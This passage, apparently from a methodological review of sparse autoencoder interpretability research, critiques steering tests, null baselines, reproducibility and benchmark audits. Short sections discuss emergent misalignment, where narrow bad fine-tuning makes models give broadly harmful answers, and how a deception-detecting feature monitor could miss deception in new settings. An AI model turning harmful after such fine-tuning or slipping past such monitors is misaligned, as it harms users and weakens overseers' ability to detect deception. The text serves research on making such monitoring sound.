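The grading may exaggerate the effect of depth. Khan and colleagues counted refusals by searching for set phrases, which found only 57.5% of them in a check against another judge. Agreement with the judge fell to 60% at a steering coefficient of 10 and 50% at 20. The method is therefore least reliable for features that need strong steering, so some of the 46 features at layer 36 may be steerable after all.

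Khan and colleagues left the results for layer 24 of the 2B model out of their main analysis because the steered text was so incoherent. They attribute this to the activation norm, which is about 2.5 times that at layer 22 (188 against 75), and say it made the same coefficients steer more strongly. This is doubtful if steering strength is measured relative to the activation. Their printed formula adds the coefficient times the decoder direction, so a larger activation norm would make the relative change smaller. If their code also multiplies by the activation norm, the relative change is the same at both layers. Recording the size of the added vector relative to the activation would have settled this.

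Their main finding is that features whose decoder directions lie close to many others are easier to steer, needing smaller coefficients. This held in Gemma 2, where the rank correlation between closeness and coefficient ranged from −0.29 to −0.55 outside layer 24. The correlation was about −0.2 in Llama 3.1 8B and near zero among the steerable features of Qwen3-8B. Khan and colleagues partly attribute the Qwen result to its SAE's training rule, which limits the number of active features per batch of text. But the Llama SAEs used the same kind of rule and kept the negative correlation, so the rule can't be the whole explanation. Training a Gemma-style SAE on Qwen would help separate the effect of the rule from that of the model.

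### One SAE before and after fine-tuning

Checkpoints are easier to compare in one respect, because a fine-tuned model normally has the same layers and activation size as its parent, so one SAE can process both. Researchers have used this to study emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code or giving bad medical advice, makes it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI linked the effect in GPT-4o to a small number of features for undesirable personas, which became more active after fine-tuning.

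One version of the method runs both checkpoints on the same prompts and averages the activations at a fixed token, such as the last one before the reply. The difference between the two averages,

$$\boldsymbol{\delta}=\bar{\mathbf{x}}_{after}-\bar{\mathbf{x}}_{before}$$

is the direction in which fine-tuning moved the model. The features whose decoder directions have the highest cosine with $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ are candidates for what changed. Measuring before the reply matters, because once the checkpoints write different answers, their features will differ simply because the text does. Steering then provides a causal check. Adding the feature in the original model should produce the new behaviour, and removing it from the fine-tuned model should reduce it.

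The same comparison can explain why a feature doesn't fire. Suppose a "deception" feature fires in the fine-tuned checkpoint but not in the original one on the same prompts, and a probe finds the concept only in the fine-tuned checkpoint. The SAE can evidently detect the concept, so the feature probably didn't fire in the original checkpoint because the model didn't represent the concept there.

A poorly fitting SAE can produce what looks like such a change. In the encoder formula, shifting every activation by $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ adds $\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\boldsymbol{\delta}$ to the sum inside the ReLU. If that sum is normally −0.5 and the shift adds 0.8, the feature fires at 0.3 everywhere, even if the shift has nothing to do with the concept. In the Gemma v1 2B case from Kissane and colleagues, where the base model's SAE failed on the chat model, a comparison would have shown many features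 that fine-tuning seemed to have switched on.

One can guard against this by comparing the SAE's reconstruction error on the same tokens at both checkpoints. If the error rose a lot after fine-tuning, the SAE needs further training on the new activations before its features can be meaningfully compared across the checkpoints. The target feature should also change more than random features that fire about as often.

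The best baseline is a third checkpoint, fine-tuned for just as long on harmless data. In Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning on good medical advice also strengthens many of the features linked to misalignment, though generally less than bad advice does. Without that baseline, one could easily mistake a general effect of fine-tuning for an effect of the bad advice.

### Choosing the layer in advance

Someone who tests every layer of a model will often find one where the result looks good, even if the method has no real effect. If each of 32 layers has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is $1-0.95^{32}\approx 81\%$. This calculation assumes the layers are independent. They aren't, so the true chance is lower, but still well above 5%.

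Large real differences between layers cause a similar problem. A paper that covered only layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B could have reported that most reasoning candidates survive token injection on the mathematics data, although only about a fifth do at layer 17. Ma and colleagues avoided this by reporting all three layers. They chose middle-to-late layers based on earlier work and a separate measure of how much of each feature's activation falls on a few tokens.

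The simplest precaution is to fix the layers by relative depth before running the test. If the best layer has to be chosen from the data, the experimenter either measures the effect on fresh prompts or selects each control the same way, by taking the best of a set of random features, one from every layer tested. The same precautions apply when choosing a steering strength or a feature.

An automatic choice of layer can also depend on the answer the model is supposed to predict. The method in *ScopeSAE* trains one SAE on activations from many layers, using for each token the layer that contributes most to predicting the next token. When Zeng and colleagues replaced those activations with the SAE's reconstruction in a small Llama model, the loss was 0.20 lower than with the original activations. They attribute this to the SAE removing parts of the activation that don't help the prediction.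 In their main experiments, however, they choose the layer using the actual next token, which a model doesn't have when it predicts text. They point out that the activation itself depends only on the earlier text, but the choice of where to replace it can still carry information about the next token. Choosing the layer by the model's own most likely next token would show how much of the gain remains without that information.

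## Comparing with random dictionaries and untrained models

A good score for a feature means little unless a random feature would score worse. In a dictionary of tens of thousands of features, some will fit almost any label or task by luck, and others will reflect patterns in the text that the model never had to learn. A null baseline shows how high scores get for these reasons by repeating the measurement with only one part of the setup randomized.

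SAEs have two main null baselines. The untrained-model baseline is an ordinary SAE trained on a language model with random weights. Because that model has learned nothing, the baseline measures how much of an SAE's score comes from the text and the model's architecture. The frozen-dictionary baseline is an SAE trained on a normal model while part of the SAE is frozen at random values. It measures how much of the score comes from having a huge dictionary to choose from, plus whatever the unfrozen parts can learn.

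### SAEs on untrained models

An SAE is trained to compress activations, and the features that compress them best may not be the ones the model uses. An online post, *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?*, gives a hypothetical example. An SAE trained on a model that plays strategy games finds a "strategic deception" feature because the deceptive moves in those games happen to cluster together. The model uses a broader "power dynamics" feature. A monitor built on the SAE's feature would miss deception in other settings.

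Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested the extreme case of a model with no learned concepts. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on the normal model and four altered versions at each size.

| Version | What is random | What it removes |
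|---|---|---|
| All weights redrawn | Every weight, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix kept | Everything the model learned |
| Embeddings kept | Every weight except the tables that turn tokens into vectors and back | Everything except the learned word vectors |
| Starting weights | The weights Pythia had before training | Everything learned, including the typical size of the weights |
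| Noise control | The input to the trained model, with a fresh random vector for every token | The link between a word and its vector |

A language model then labelled 100 features per SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and untrained versions overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. Reconstruction quality in the untrained versions was also much closer to the trained model's than to the control's. Label scores for trained and untrained versions differed more in the smallest models, which fits the clear difference Bricken and colleagues found in a one-layer model.

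The features from untrained models show why this happens. One in layer 20 fires on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Random weights still turn the same token into a similar vector each time, so an SAE can learn a feature for it. In the simplest case, the input is a sum of a few directions, $\mathbf{x}=D\mathbf{z}$, where $D$ holds the directions and most entries of $\mathbf{z}$ are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

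$$W\mathbf{x}=(WD)\,\mathbf{z}$$

The directions have changed, but $\mathbf{z}$ is as sparse as before, so the SAE has the same structure to find. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks can make their inputs sparser, but did not establish which effect matters more.

The trained and untrained models did differ in how many different words set off a feature. Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy

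$$H=-\sum_w p_w\log p_w$$

where $p_w$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token $w$ in its strongest examples. It is zero for a feature that fires on only one token. (The entropy that Lin and colleagues used measured something else, the influence of earlier tokens.) In the trained models, this entropy rose with depth. In the untrained ones it stayed low.

Averages of label scores can hide this difference. Heap and colleagues print the scores of 16 randomly chosen features from the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model, two from each of eight layers. The average entropy is 0.14 and the average label score is 0.92 in the four earlier layers, compared with 0.52 and 0.79 in the four later layers. The sample is small, but it suggests that simple word detectors, which an untrained model also provides, get higher label scores. Only the trained model had features with both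 high entropy and high label scores. One of them, in layer 20, fires on pieces of many different surnames, including those of Angelina Jolie and Olivia Colman, and its label scores 0.90.

A test that takes much less compute gives most of the same information about a single feature. The experimenter records the feature's average activation on each token in one set of texts, then uses this lookup table to predict its activations in another. If the predictions are almost perfect, the feature is a word detector and doesn't require a trained model. This result counts only against a label that describes more than a word, not against the feature itself, since a trained model has to represent words too.

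The result may also depend on the kind of data. Heap and colleagues cite a study of chess models in which SAEs found considerably more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. They suggest that language is unusual because a rare word usually has a meaning of its own, whereas a useful chess concept, such as a fork, needn't be rare or appear directly in the input. They claim only that average label scores can't show whether SAEs learn anything extra from trained language models.

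### Known features in artificial data

Results from a frozen dictionary are easier to interpret once we know how well ordinary SAEs recover known directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known directions, with an average of 20 active in each example. They gave the SAEs 3,200 features and an L0 of 20 to match the data. They counted a true direction as recovered if its cosine similarity with the closest decoder direction was above 0.8.

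In the simpler version, every direction was active equally often. TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of features on each example, recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 directions. The other three designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions; BatchTopK recovered 3. The problem is hard, with a fifth as many active directions as dimensions, but the TopK result shows that it is solvable.

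In the more realistic version, some directions were active in about 1 example in 16 and others in about 1 in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. With these frequencies, the most common 7–9% of directions account for roughly 50–60% of all activity, so an SAE can explain most of the variance without learning the rare ones. High explained variance is therefore especially weak evidence for a feature that represents a rare concept.

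The directions in this test activate independently, unlike real concepts, so the researchers repeated it on *SynthSAEBench*, where features are correlated. TopK again came closest to the true features, with an average best cosine of 0.64 at an L0 of 20, compared with 0.31–0.44 for the other designs.

### SAEs with frozen random parts

Real activations come without a list of true features, so Korznikov and colleagues built three baselines for comparison. In the frozen-decoder SAE, the decoder directions keep their random starting values and training changes only the encoder. In the frozen-encoder SAE, each feature responds to a fixed random direction, and training can adjust only the feature's threshold and what it adds to the reconstruction. In the soft-frozen SAE, the decoder directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

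They trained these on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 features, and compared them with fully trained SAEs. One task was sparse probing, here with only the best feature. Another was editing, tested with RAVEL. For example, the experimenter replaces some feature activations on "Paris" with those from "Tokyo" to make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about the language spoken there. The score averages how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

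The paper's main claim is that the baselines match fully trained SAEs on label scores (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). No single baseline produces all three scores. The editing score comes from the soft-frozen SAE, which also has a label score close to the fully trained SAE's. The probing score comes from an SAE with a frozen decoder whose random directions vary in the same way as real activations, and that SAE scored only 0.55 on editing.

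The soft-frozen SAE is also far from random. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its random start $\mathbf{r}$ can have the form

$$\mathbf{d}=0.8\,\mathbf{r}+0.6\,\mathbf{u}$$

where $\mathbf{u}$ is any learned direction at a right angle to $\mathbf{r}$. All three vectors have length 1, because $0.8^2+0.6^2=1$. The direction can therefore have a cosine of 0.6 with a true feature. In Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{2304}\approx0.02$. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen direction has practically no chance of coming within 0.8 of an arbitrary true feature. That is correct, but 0.6 is still about 29 times the typical random value, and the encoder is free to learn whatever it likes.

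Their results show how much this freedom matters. The table is for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160, all with starting directions that were equally likely to point anywhere.

| SAE | Largest learned part of the decoder direction | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 1.00 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen, cosine at least 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
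| Soft-frozen, cosine at least 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| Soft-frozen, cosine at least 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| Frozen decoder | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| Frozen encoder | 1.00 | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues stress how little the downstream scores fall as the limit tightens from 0.80 to 0.95. But freezing the decoder completely has a much larger effect than any of those steps, lowering explained variance from 0.691 to 0.430 and the editing score from 0.681 to 0.562. Even a small learned part therefore contributes a lot to both scores. The strictly frozen JumpReLU versions also explain only about 58% and 60% of the variance, compared with 85% after full training.

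The editing scores also need to be compared with a baseline of about 0.5, the average for an edit that changes nothing, which would score 0 on the target fact and about 1 on the other facts. The frozen-decoder SAE's gain over that baseline is only about a quarter of the fully trained SAE's. In layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, all the SAEs scored between 0.48 and 0.53, so the apparent match may only mean that none of them could edit the facts. RAVEL also learns which features to swap and can swap many at once, so its scores provide little evidence about any single feature.

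Across two SAE designs and three layers, the fully trained SAEs beat the frozen ones by a statistically significant margin in all 30 comparisons of explained variance. They did so in 21 of 30 comparisons for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With three training runs per SAE, a non-significant difference isn't good evidence that the two perform equally well.

The results still support the narrower conclusion that a largely random dictionary can get a respectable score. The best single feature from the frozen encoder scored 0.638 on sparse probing, where guessing gives 0.5. Its lead over guessing is more than 60% of the fully trained SAE's, although everything that determines when these features fire is random except the threshold. Korznikov and colleagues attribute such scores to choosing from tens of thousands of features, some of which match a concept by chance. They describe their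 findings as a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". There seems to be no published reply yet.

For a single feature, the frozen encoder is the right comparison for a label score, because the label describes when the feature fires. A frozen decoder leaves the encoder free to learn that. About 30% of the frozen encoder's features had label scores above 0.7, so a score of 0.7 is unremarkable. To judge a higher one, the experimenter can label $N$ features from the frozen SAE in the same way and compute

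$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of random features that score at least as high}}{1+N}$$

If 3 of 200 random features do at least as well as the target, $p$ is $4/201$, or about 2%. This p-value is more useful than a comparison of two averages. It also works for probing scores, as long as each random feature was selected the same way as the target. If the target was the best of many features, each random feature should be the best of equally many random ones.

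### Does another training run find the same feature?

SAE training starts from random values, and different starting values can produce a different dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in these values. They matched the features in each pair with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

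Only 30% of features were shared between training runs for an SAE with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% for a smaller SAE on Pythia 160M. Across nine training runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a given SAE appeared in none of the other eight. Chance alone is unlikely to produce matches that meet the threshold, because in Pythia's 768 dimensions the best match among 32,768 random directions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.15.

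Features that don't reappear can still have good labels. One feature, which fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, had a label score of 0.865 but a similarity of only 0.10 to its partner in the other SAE. On average, though, features that more SAEs shared had better label scores. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations, but shouldn't be treated as a complete list of the features the model uses.

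Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* reports a consistency of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on real activations, and argues that researchers should treat agreement between runs as a basic quality requirement. But 0.80 is the average cosine between paired features, not the share of features that match. If 60% of pairs had a cosine of 1 and 40% had a cosine of 0.5, the average would be 0.80 even though 40% of the features had no close match. So the two papers' figures are compatible, even if their conclusions sound opposed.

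Two papers disagree about which SAE designs are stable. On artificial data, Song and colleagues found that TopK SAEs matched the true features much better than standard SAEs did, with an average cosine similarity of 0.97 against 0.63. Paulo and Belrose found that standard SAEs with the older sparsity penalty agreed more between runs on GPT-2 than TopK SAEs did. The artificial test had only 16 features in 8 dimensions, so the GPT-2 result is probably the better guide to real dictionaries.

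Song and colleagues also offer a proof that TopK SAEs should converge on the same features. It requires perfect reconstruction, exactly $k$ active features per example, and a dictionary of $d$ features in which no two sparse combinations give the same vector. It also requires a special set of

$$n=k\binom{d}{k}^2$$

examples. For the test with 16 features and 3 active, this is 940,800 examples, far more than the 50,000 they used. The SAE did well anyway, so the condition is stricter than necessary, but a real SAE meets neither it nor the requirement of perfect reconstruction. The proof shows that agreement is possible in principle and can't tell us how much to expect.

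Whether SAEs agree on a feature can be a misleading test of whether the feature is real. Paulo and Belrose report that Google's interpretability team told them every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed. Korznikov and colleagues found that most decoder directions in one of their SAEs stayed close to their starting values early in training, even after reconstruction had nearly levelled off. Two Gemma Scope features may therefore have similar directions partly because they started in the same place. Too little training can also make a real feature look irreproducible. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* found, in experiments with limited computing power, that reconstruction could look finished while decoder similarity between runs was within 1.5% of that between random dictionaries. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026)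 also warns that similar behaviour doesn't guarantee reproducible features.

If a feature reappears in several runs with different seeds, it is unlikely to be an accident of one run, but it could still be a word detector that would also appear in an untrained model. If it doesn't reappear, the next step is to compare the SAEs' activations on the same texts, because the other SAEs may have split the concept or expressed it through several features.

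### Choosing from thousands of features

Suppose someone tests all 16,384 features of an SAE for a link with deception and keeps those with $p<0.01$. Even if none is linked, about $16{,}384\times0.01\approx164$ will pass. If 100 features really are linked and the test detects 80 of them, about 243 features will pass, and about two-thirds of those will be false positives.

The strictest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false positive below 5%, each feature would need a $p$ below about 0.000003, which many real but weak links would fail to reach. Retesting the 243 candidates on new texts is often better. At the original threshold, fewer than two of the false candidates should pass by chance.

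A researcher who chooses a feature before seeing any results, for example by its label, and tests only that feature has made one comparison and can use the ordinary threshold.

### The knockoff filter

In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Tsogt-Ochir Enkhbayar uses a statistical method that aims to limit the false discovery rate, the share of finds that are false. The method gives every feature an artificial double, called a knockoff, and keeps the features that clearly outperform their knockoffs. The example task was to tell positive from negative film reviews, using 4,096 sentences and an SAE on Pythia 70M.

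1. **Reduce the list.** Of 32,768 features, keep the 512 with the highest average activation. This step doesn't use the sentiment labels, so it can't favour features that match them by luck, but it does drop rare ones.
2. **Make the knockoffs.** For each feature, generate an artificial variable that has the same pattern of correlations with the other features. The generator never sees the sentiment labels, so a knockoff can't add any information about sentiment. Swapping a feature with its knockoff should leave the overall statistics of the data unchanged.
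3. **Let them compete.** Train one logistic regression to predict sentiment from all 1,024 variables, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero.
4. **Score each pair.** If $\beta_j$ is the weight on feature $j$ and $\tilde\beta_j$ the weight on its knockoff, the score is $W_j=|\beta_j|-|\tilde\beta_j|$. A useless feature is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it, so its score is equally likely to be positive or negative.
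5. **Set the threshold.** Let $N_+(t)$ be the number of features that score $t$ or more, and $N_-(t)$ the number that score $-t$ or less. For a target false discovery rate $q$, the threshold $\tau$ is the smallest value $t$ among the sizes $|W_j|$ that satisfies the condition below.

$$\frac{1+N_-(t)}{\max(1,\,N_+(t))}\le q$$

6. **Keep** every feature with $W_j\ge\tau$.

The threshold works because the scores of useless features are symmetric around zero. If 11 features score $-t$ or lower, about 11 useless ones probably score $t$ or higher, so the numerator estimates how many of the passing features are useless. With $q=0.1$, the threshold was 0.158 and 129 features passed, which means that at most 11 scored $-0.158$ or lower.

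Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the features carry information about sentiment and 75% don't. The method doesn't support the second figure, because it limits false finds but not misses. Of the 512 scores, 332 were positive. If the scores of useless features split evenly around zero, at most about 360 features are useless and at least 150 are informative. The 10% limit on false finds is an average over many repetitions, so this list could contain more than 13 of them.

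A bigger concern is that the knockoff generator assumes activations follow a bell curve, but SAE activations are zero most of the time and never negative. A bell-curve knockoff is almost never exactly zero, so it doesn't resemble the feature it is supposed to replace, and the guarantee may not hold. The paper also reports results from only one random draw of knockoffs, and gives accuracy (77.4%) only on the sentences used to train the regression.

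Shuffling the sentiment labels and rerunning the filter several times would check for the first problem. No feature should carry information about shuffled labels, so any selected feature is a false positive, and the filter should select nothing in at least 90% of runs. Repeating the original analysis with several sets of knockoffs would show which features pass consistently.

Even a perfect filter detects only association, so it would also pass a feature that tracks an accidental difference in punctuation between the two sets of reviews.

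### Matching the baseline to the doubt

| Doubt about the feature | Comparison | The doubt remains if |
|---|---|---|
| It may only detect a word | A lookup table from tokens to activations, or an SAE on an untrained model | The table predicts nearly all of its activation |
| Its label score may be nothing special | Labelled features from a frozen-encoder SAE | Many random features score as high |
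| Its decoder direction may not matter | A frozen-decoder SAE for editing, or random directions for steering | The random version works as well |
| It may be an accident of one training run | SAEs trained from other random seeds | No feature or small group fires on the same texts |
| It may be the luckiest of thousands | Fresh texts, a corrected threshold or knockoffs | The link disappears |
| It may track an accidental difference between two sets of texts | Near misses and texts from a second source | It follows the accidental difference |

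The tests with fresh texts and the lookup table take minutes, so they come first. Retraining took Korznikov and colleagues about 12 hours on one high-end graphics processor for each SAE, and Heap and colleagues about 70 hours for each version of their largest model. Retraining is worth the time for a claim about a whole dictionary or for a feature that people will rely on, and the same baseline SAEs can then be used for every feature in the dictionary.

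A failed comparison is evidence only against the claim it tests. The layer 29 feature in Llama 3.1 8B that fires on "coff" would probably fail a comparison with a lookup table, since its activation seems to depend on one token. That failure would be further evidence against the label "references to coffee", but it would support the corrected label. It also wouldn't cast doubt on the steering result, in which suppressing the feature made the model write "casket" instead of "coffin".

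## Checking the evaluation itself

A random baseline goes through the same evaluation as the feature it is compared with, so if the judge miscounts or the score rewards the wrong thing, both results are wrong and the comparison may not reveal the error. The evaluation therefore needs its own tests. The most thorough example is Chanin's audit of the SAEBench benchmarks, which covers average scores for whole SAEs, though most of its checks also work on a score for a single feature.

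### What the audited scores measure

Chanin audited six of SAEBench's scores. Four use measures from earlier tests: sparse probing on five datasets, sae-probes (a larger version that uses Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets), automatic label scores, and RAVEL's fact editing. The other two, Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) and Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP), test whether setting a few features to zero removes one piece of information without changing the rest.

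SCR starts with a probe that has learned a bad habit. For example, the tester trains it to recognise doctors from short biographies in which every doctor is a man and everyone else is a woman, so it can succeed by detecting gender. The tester then finds the $N$ features most associated with gender, sets them to zero, and tries the probe on a balanced set of biographies. The score is the share of the lost accuracy that comes back:

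$$\text{SCR}=\frac{A_{removed}-A_{biased}}{A_{fair}-A_{biased}}$$

Here $A_{fair}$ is the accuracy of a probe trained on balanced data. If the biased probe's accuracy is 60% before the removal and 75% after it, and the fair probe's accuracy is 90%, the score is 0.5.

TPP uses four professions with one probe for each. The tester picks a profession, sets to zero the $N$ features whose removal hurts its probe most, and subtracts the average damage to the other three probes:

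$$\text{TPP}=\Delta_{target}-\overline{\Delta}_{others}$$

If the target probe loses 20 percentage points and the others lose 5 on average, the score is 0.15. SAEBench reports both scores for values of $N$ from 2 to 500, and the audit treats $N = 10$ as the standard setting.

### Repeating the same measurement

The easiest check is to run the evaluation again with a new random seed and nothing else changed. Chanin did this five times for one of Google's SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, with about 65,000 features. The SAE was the same each time, so any spread in the scores was noise. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the five scores, two SAEs scored once each must differ by at least

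$$|\Delta|^*=t_{0.025,\,4}\,\sqrt{2}\,s\approx 3.93\,s$$

before the difference is reliable at the 95% level. The factor $t_{0.025,4}$ is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of the noise.

The table lists these thresholds and the results of the audit's other two parts, which tested whether each score tracks true quality on artificial data and whether it distinguishes between different SAEs.

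| Score | Mean | Smallest reliable difference | Rank correlation with true quality | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 1 feature | 0.763 | 0.004 | not tested separately | 5.4–6.6 |
| Sparse probing, 1 feature | 0.722 | 0.035 | +0.70 | 4.2 |
| RAVEL, other facts left alone | 0.706 | 0.004 | can't be tested | 2.6 |
| Label score | 0.839 | 0.016 | can't be tested | 1.8 |
| SCR, $N=10$ | 0.174 | 0.031 | +0.65 | 3.5–3.9 |
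| SCR, $N=500$ | 0.351 | 0.086 | −0.64 | 1.5 |
| TPP, $N=10$ | 0.025 | 0.039 | −0.03 | 1.1–1.6 |
| TPP, $N=500$ | 0.345 | 0.039 | +0.60 | 1.1–1.6 |

At the standard setting, the smallest reliable difference in TPP is larger than this SAE's score, so another SAE would have to score more than twice as high for a single run to show that it was better.

Averaging several runs helps, but less than Chanin suggests. With $S$ runs per SAE, the threshold is $t_{0.025,\,2S-2}\,s\sqrt{2/S}$. Chanin gives this as about $1.6\,s$ for three runs and $1.0\,s$ for five, but the formula gives $2.3\,s$ and $1.5\,s$. For SCR at $N=500$, two SAEs with five runs each would need to differ by about 0.032, not 0.022.

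Someone testing a single feature can apply the same rule by running the steering test five times, each with new seeds for the model's sampling and the judge. This measures only the noise from sampling and judging. When every run uses the same 30 questions, the five scores can agree closely and still be misleading if those questions are unusual.

### Feeding the evaluation cases with known answers

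A good evaluation should give a bad score to something broken on purpose. Chanin took an SAE for Gemma 2 2B and shuffled its decoder, so that each feature fired exactly as before but had another feature's direction. A second broken version had random weights, with the threshold set to keep L0 the same. These runs used a reduced set of tests, so the scores differ from those above.

| Score | Original | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
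|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 5 features | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes, 5 features | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Label score | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL, other facts left alone | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, $N=10$ | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, $N=10$ | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

The shuffling did not affect the probing scores or the label score because they use only the encoder. A feature can therefore have an excellent label score even when its decoder direction corresponds to something else.

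The last three scores do depend on the decoder, and RAVEL and SCR fell sharply. Chanin counts TPP as a clear pass too, but TPP's original score varied so much between the three runs (a standard deviation of 0.029) that the drop is only about 2.4 standard errors. With three runs per version, a drop of that size could be chance.

Breaking an SAE tests whether a score can detect severe failure. Testing whether the score can rank working SAEs requires knowing their true quality, so the audit used *SynthSAEBench*, which Chanin co-wrote. Its artificial activations are sums of directions drawn from a known set of 16,384, some of which are far more common than others. About two-thirds of the directions belong to 128 trees, in which a child can be active only when its parent is, and siblings are never active together. Chanin trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 features each on these activations, covering five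 designs and seven levels of sparsity.

The main measure of true quality pairs each decoder direction with one true direction and averages the cosine similarities. A second measure, an F1 score, shows how well each feature's firing matches that of its true counterpart. Chanin then built artificial versions of the benchmarks. One probing task, for example, is to detect whether true direction 1,347 is active. Label scores and RAVEL need real language, so the artificial benchmarks don't cover them.

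Sparse probing tracked true quality fairly well, but its scores saturated on the simplest tasks. With 16 features per probe, almost every trained SAE scored above 0.99 on these tasks, although the average cosines ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A near-perfect probing score therefore doesn't mean that the SAE has found the true features.

TPP at $N=10$ was almost unrelated to the average cosine, and SAEs with higher F1 tended to score lower on TPP (rank correlation −0.69). TPP correlated more strongly (+0.42) with the average cosine for rare directions that the SAEs had no room to learn. Chanin suggests that TPP may partly measure how features mix several concepts.

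SCR at $N=10$ correlated well with the average cosine, but a perfect SAE, built from the true directions, scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. At $N=500$, better SAEs tended to score worse. This is probably because $N$ is fixed. If one feature carries all the information about gender, removing ten features also removes nine unrelated ones, and removing 500 removes many more. An SAE that spreads gender over ten features loses less unrelated information.

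Chanin also repeated the test on three variants of the artificial data. Among the trained SAEs, SCR's correlation with the average cosine at $N=10$ ranged from +0.90 to −0.10, which Chanin considers too wide a range to be noise from sampling the tasks. But each variant had only five trained SAEs, and a rank correlation over five items has a standard error of about 0.5 when there is no real relation. The range is therefore weaker evidence of a real difference between the variants than it appears.

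### Does the score separate good SAEs from bad ones?

The third part of the audit followed four SAEs through 1.5 billion tokens of training on Gemma 2 2B. They had two different designs and two levels of sparsity, so a useful score should tell them apart easily. The signal-to-noise ratio in the first table is

$$\text{SNR}=\frac{\text{standard deviation between the SAEs' average scores}}{\text{standard deviation between snapshots of one SAE}}$$

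after correcting for steady trends. At a ratio of 1, the gap between two SAEs is about as large as the wobble from one snapshot to the next. Reconstruction error reached 14.2. None of the scores for feature quality came close, though sae-probes did best.

Some scores also got worse during training. TPP fell for all four SAEs when $N$ was 50 or more, and SCR fell at the standard setting for the two BatchTopK SAEs, even though their reconstruction was improving. Someone using these scores to compare two snapshots could therefore pick the worse one. Chanin says that the declines at $N=500$ imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one, but this overstates the evidence, because the fitted trends leave out the first 100 million tokens and the SAE with random weights scored close to zero on both tests at $N=10$.

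Researchers usually compare SAEs that are much more alike. For this case, Chanin trained four variants of one matryoshka design, each from three random seeds, and split the variation in 34 scores into differences between variants, between seeds and between snapshots. Only seven scores clearly distinguished the variants. Four of these were basic measures such as reconstruction error, and the others were sae-probes with one and with five features and RAVEL's measure of whether other facts stay the same. For nine of the 34 scores, each seed produced a different winner. (That would happen 38% of the time if the winners were random, so it illustrates the problem without adding much evidence.)

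Chanin recommends abandoning both SCR and TPP. The case against TPP is strong, since at the standard setting it is noisy and unrelated to the average cosine. SCR at $N=10$ does better in the table than that recommendation suggests, with a signal-to-noise ratio about twice that of label scores. The better argument against SCR is that changing $N$ can reverse the ranking. An SCR score at one value of $N$ can't show that an SAE isolates a concept, because that claim should hold at several values.

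The equivalent check for a test of a single feature is to run it on a few features whose quality is already known. In Llama 3.1 8B, a test of coffee features should rank the layer 18 feature for mentions of coffee above the layer 29 feature that responds to "coff", and both above a random feature. If it doesn't, the test isn't ready to use on features nobody has examined.

### How many questions a steering result needs

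A small steering experiment by Ma and colleagues shows why the size of the test set matters. They steered Gemma 3 12B with each of its three top-ranked candidate reasoning features and measured accuracy on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 and on GPQA Diamond. They don't give the size of GPQA Diamond, but it has 198 questions, and all of their percentages for it match whole numbers out of 198.

| Steered feature | AIME, correct of 30 | GPQA, correct of 198 |
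|---|---|---|
| None | 8 (26.7%) | 75 (37.9%) |
| 1053 | 6 (20.0%) | 27 (13.6%) |
| 0 | 3 (10.0%) | 40 (20.2%) |
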